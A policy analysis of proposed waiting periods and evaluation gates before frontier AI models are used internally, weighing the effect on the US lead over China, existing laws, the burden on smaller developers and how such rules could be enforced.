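In the 60-day example, a developer that adopts a 14-day wait alone loses 5.6 days of its lead each year until a rival adopts the same wait. If a law made every US developer wait, the rival would also lose about 5.6 days a year, and the lead would stay close to 60 days. But every US developer would progress more slowly, and developers outside the law, mainly in China, would get closer to them.

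A common rule would shift developers' relative positions somewhat, because the same wait sets a developer back more if its research gains more from new models. Suppose that over a year, AI help doubles one company's pace of research and raises another's by only 11%. A 14-day wait for every model would set the first company back by about 10 days and the second by about 1.5. If the first company is the leader, its lead would shrink by about 8 days a year.

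Developers can't easily arrange such a rule among themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. His November proposals would put the rule into law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under these proposals, an authority could halt the training or internal use of a frontier model, and states could go beyond the federal minimum in most areas.

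### Which laws already reach internal use

The burden of a common rule is only what it adds to developers' existing duties. Kwon and Casper compared the main laws and one federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Duties that reach internal use | Duties that start only at release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published framework covering risks from internal use; review before extensive internal use; confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | Public transparency report on the model |
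| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, but incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | Public transparency report on the model |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; a general safety framework; reports of serious incidents | Detailed report on the model's abilities and test results |
| AIREA (proposed) | Code, training data and weights if the government asks for them | Ban on releasing a system that does not comply |

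It is unclear how far the EU rules cover a model that only staff use. Kwon and Casper think the rules cover most such models, because a company that connects a model to its internal tools is putting a system into service, but no one has tested that reading.

Newer federal bills would add similar duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 and described by Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research.

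Nearly all of these duties are paperwork. A quarterly summary can cover every model a developer trained that quarter without delaying any of them. Large US developers will have to do much of this reporting anyway, but a fixed waiting period or a minimum standard that models must meet before use would be a new legal burden.

Kwon and Casper argue that extending the rules to internal use need not create new compliance burdens, because developers already do the same work for the models they sell. Apart from the delay, that is true of models headed for release, but not of a model the developer never plans to release, like OpenAI's research prototype, because it wouldn't otherwise go through release testing.

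### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In a passage of his September essay that Qian quotes, Amodei also argued that if democracies together slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes limiting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorized distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. In November he said US models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker.

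On this view, a wait for every new model shortens the lead further each year. The table starts from a lead of seven months, or 213 days, and assumes that Chinese developers continue at the same pace and that the lead would otherwise stay constant.

| Wait for every US developer | US progress lost in a year | Lead left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5.6 to 10 days | 203 to 207 days |
| 60 days | 24 to 39 days | 174 to 189 days |
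| 90 days | 36 to 57 days | 156 to 177 days |

The smaller losses are based on assuming four new models a year and 10% slower research during each wait. The larger ones are based on assuming that AI help doubles the pace of research over the year.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the nine-month lag it suggested would slow US developers by about 40% at first. If that slowdown lasted all year, they would lose 146 days, more than two thirds of a seven-month lead over China. Even the waits Amodei wants Congress to require would delay them by 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, if the group's simulation is right. That is at least half of the lead.

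### How far behind Chinese developers are

Whether a day of lost US progress shortens the US lead by a full day depends on how Chinese developers make progress. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down. It estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow US work.

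The estimate of the current gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but US companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore suggests adding about two months to the US lead.

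The size of the US lead over China depends heavily on the date it is measured from, as Claude Mythos illustrates. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a think-tank forecast that a Chinese model will match Mythos in February 2027. That would be eight months after Anthropic released a public model of the same tier, but a year after its staff started using Mythos. The forecast may be wrong, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu expects to match Mythos sooner.

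The larger estimate, for a China that can't follow, starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where Fist and Khan work, estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that should give the US a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months, based partly on experiments that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran with its R1 model.

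The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch measures, which supports the estimate. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates vary widely. ChinaTalk suggests that following is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to do it. A developer a few months behind can also buy the datasets and practice environments that US companies paid a premium for, at a fraction of the price. It learns which research ideas worked and may benefit from stolen secrets.

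These estimates suggest that slowing down by giving up computing would use up less of the lead than people assume, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing. If sixteen times the computing is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three months. US developers that gave up half their AI computing would then lose about three months of their lead, rather than half of it.

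The other reason is that if US models improve more slowly, Chinese developers have less to copy, so they slow down too. As they catch up, they have to do more of the work themselves, with far fewer chips. The table above leaves this out, so it probably overstates how much of the lead a common rule would use up.

### Restricting research or delaying release

ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways of slowing down. The first is a rule that limits research inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk predicts that this would lose the US a good part of its lead, but not all of it. The second is for companies to keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. The true gap then stays the same or widens, because Chinese developers wait longer for new models to learn from. If following US work saves them six months and US companies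 hold their models for an extra six, the gap in public rankings stays roughly the same.

An end-of-training rule resembles the limit on research. A gate or waiting period slows the developer's own work, but the model may still go on sale on the planned date, in which case Chinese developers get its outputs as early as before. The rule then reduces the US lead somewhat without directly slowing Chinese developers, though they also have less to copy as US progress slows. If the rule also delays the release, the US recovers some of the lost lead, but customers have to wait.

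How much of its lead the US recovers depends on how much Chinese developers still rely on copying US models, which may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If those results hold, the US lead should grow on its own, which would leave more room to slow research. Delaying a release would also keep less from China, because Chinese developers could copy less from a released model.

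These defenses may not hold. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its own, and a model's code and commands stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese developers also seem to have copied coding more than any other skill. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from one developer, MiniMax, which was focusing on coding agents.

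Export controls could change the US lead more than a short wait would. A US rule that took effect on 19 November covers some overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. This rented computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to the institute's figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. At about three months per doubling, losing all of it would add about 40 days to the US lead. On the lower estimate, four 90-day waits in a year would shorten the lead by roughly the same amount.

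The real effect could be smaller. Hindustan Times expects some Chinese companies to lease computing through middlemen, and the largest ones have stockpiled chips. The effect could also be larger for some developers. According to Lin, a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told Reuters that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing.

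### Does every month count?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the US lead over China is too short to give up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and "So really, every month counts". Trump has refused to slow down for a similar reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

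This objection is stronger against long waits than short ones. In the table, a 14-day rule for every US developer uses up between a fifth and a third of a month of the lead each year, and a 90-day rule uses up one to two months. Someone concerned about losing that time can accept a 14-day rule and still reject a 90-day one.

A stricter version of the argument is that the US can't risk losing any of its lead, because nobody knows how reliable the benchmarks are or what China might do next. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that without a number, people can always use "get ahead first" to oppose any rule on pace. Qian also thinks China's supposed advantages matter little for a slowdown of this length. For example, cheap electricity can't replace missing chips, and 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers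 who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025.

The stronger part of Sacks's case is that a month of lead may be worth more once AI does most AI research, because the leading country may then be able to do things that the other can't defend against. That makes both losing the lead and a mistake by the leader more dangerous. It also matters whether Chinese developers would go much further once they caught up. thezvi doubts that they would in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

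The AI Futures Project objects to staying within the lead for a different reason. It believes that making the risks very small takes many years of slowdown. If so, a lead of seven months, or even 14, is too short, and the US would need an agreement under which China slowed down as well.

Such an agreement seems far off. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, says Beijing takes AI risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. Sinocism's *Sharp China* podcast also concluded that a push for a pacing deal was unlikely to succeed. Fist and colleagues want the US to prepare anyway by developing technology that would let governments that distrust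 each other check that both are complying.

Chinese developers already face some regulatory burdens. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, told ChinaTalk that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their first approvals. Compliance still takes many employee hours, but most of that work is checking before release that models follow China's censorship rules, and it does little to slow research inside the company.

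### Do common rules favor the largest developers?

A waiting period slows large and small developers by roughly the same proportion if they gain equally from their new models. Secure clusters, risk reports and outside evaluators are closer to fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made this complaint about Amodei's proposals, arguing that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out.

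A size threshold that exempts start-ups would address much of this. In June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposed rules that would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

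Above the threshold, the burden still falls more heavily on smaller developers. If compliance cost $20 million a year regardless of company size (an invented figure), it would take 4% of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, and about 0.03% from Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. That would be unlikely to drive a company out, since $20 million is 2% of a $1 billion research budget. But it could persuade a growing company to stay just under the threshold.

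The shortage of independent testers may matter more than the expense of hiring them. Testers are already short of time, and a law that made every covered developer hire them would let the richest companies outbid the rest. A rule that required outside review before internal use could then delay a small developer for weeks longer than a large one. Fist and colleagues list two relevant conditions for any AI policy, which are that it should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulator that is easy to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

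### Enforcing a rule about what happens inside a company

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model, but not which models its staff use. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes some powers circular. Under AIREA, the government could demand a developer's weights, but it would first have to know which companies had models worth requesting. Regulators in California and New York get summaries of internal risks but can't independently check them.

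If nobody can check whether developers follow a common rule, it mainly burdens the honest ones. A developer that observes a 90-day wait and loses 36 days a year while its rival secretly ignores the rule is in the same position as if it had acted alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a precedent in Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

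Companies can easily meet a requirement for written reports without changing what they do. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard for a determined company to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. With enough access, they could check compliance with much of an end-of-training rule.

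| Safeguard | What an evaluator could check | What would stay hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Who loaded the new model, and with what permissions | Whether a project labeled safety research really is |
| Monitoring | Whether monitors covered every job, and what staff did about alerts | What happened in jobs that left no records |
| Evaluation gate | Which checkpoint the testers used, and whether sign-off came before access | Whether the tests were good enough |
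| Waiting period | When training ended, and when research jobs first used the model | Whether a nearly finished copy should have counted |

A careful developer already logs most of the items in the middle column for its own purposes, so the extra burden on it is modest. The burden is greater for a company that has to start keeping these logs, and for any company that worries about outsiders seeing its training methods.

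Evaluators can find violations but can't punish them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the comparison with banks because bank supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that grow with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead regulators, or a ban on new releases until the company shows that its internal use complies.

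The penalty needed to deter a developer from breaking the rule depends on the chance of getting caught. If breaking it were worth $1 billion a year and regulators had a 5% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion. If evaluators raised that chance to 25%, a fine above $4 billion would be enough. A ban on releases could have a similar effect without such a large fine, because new models bring in much of a developer's revenue.
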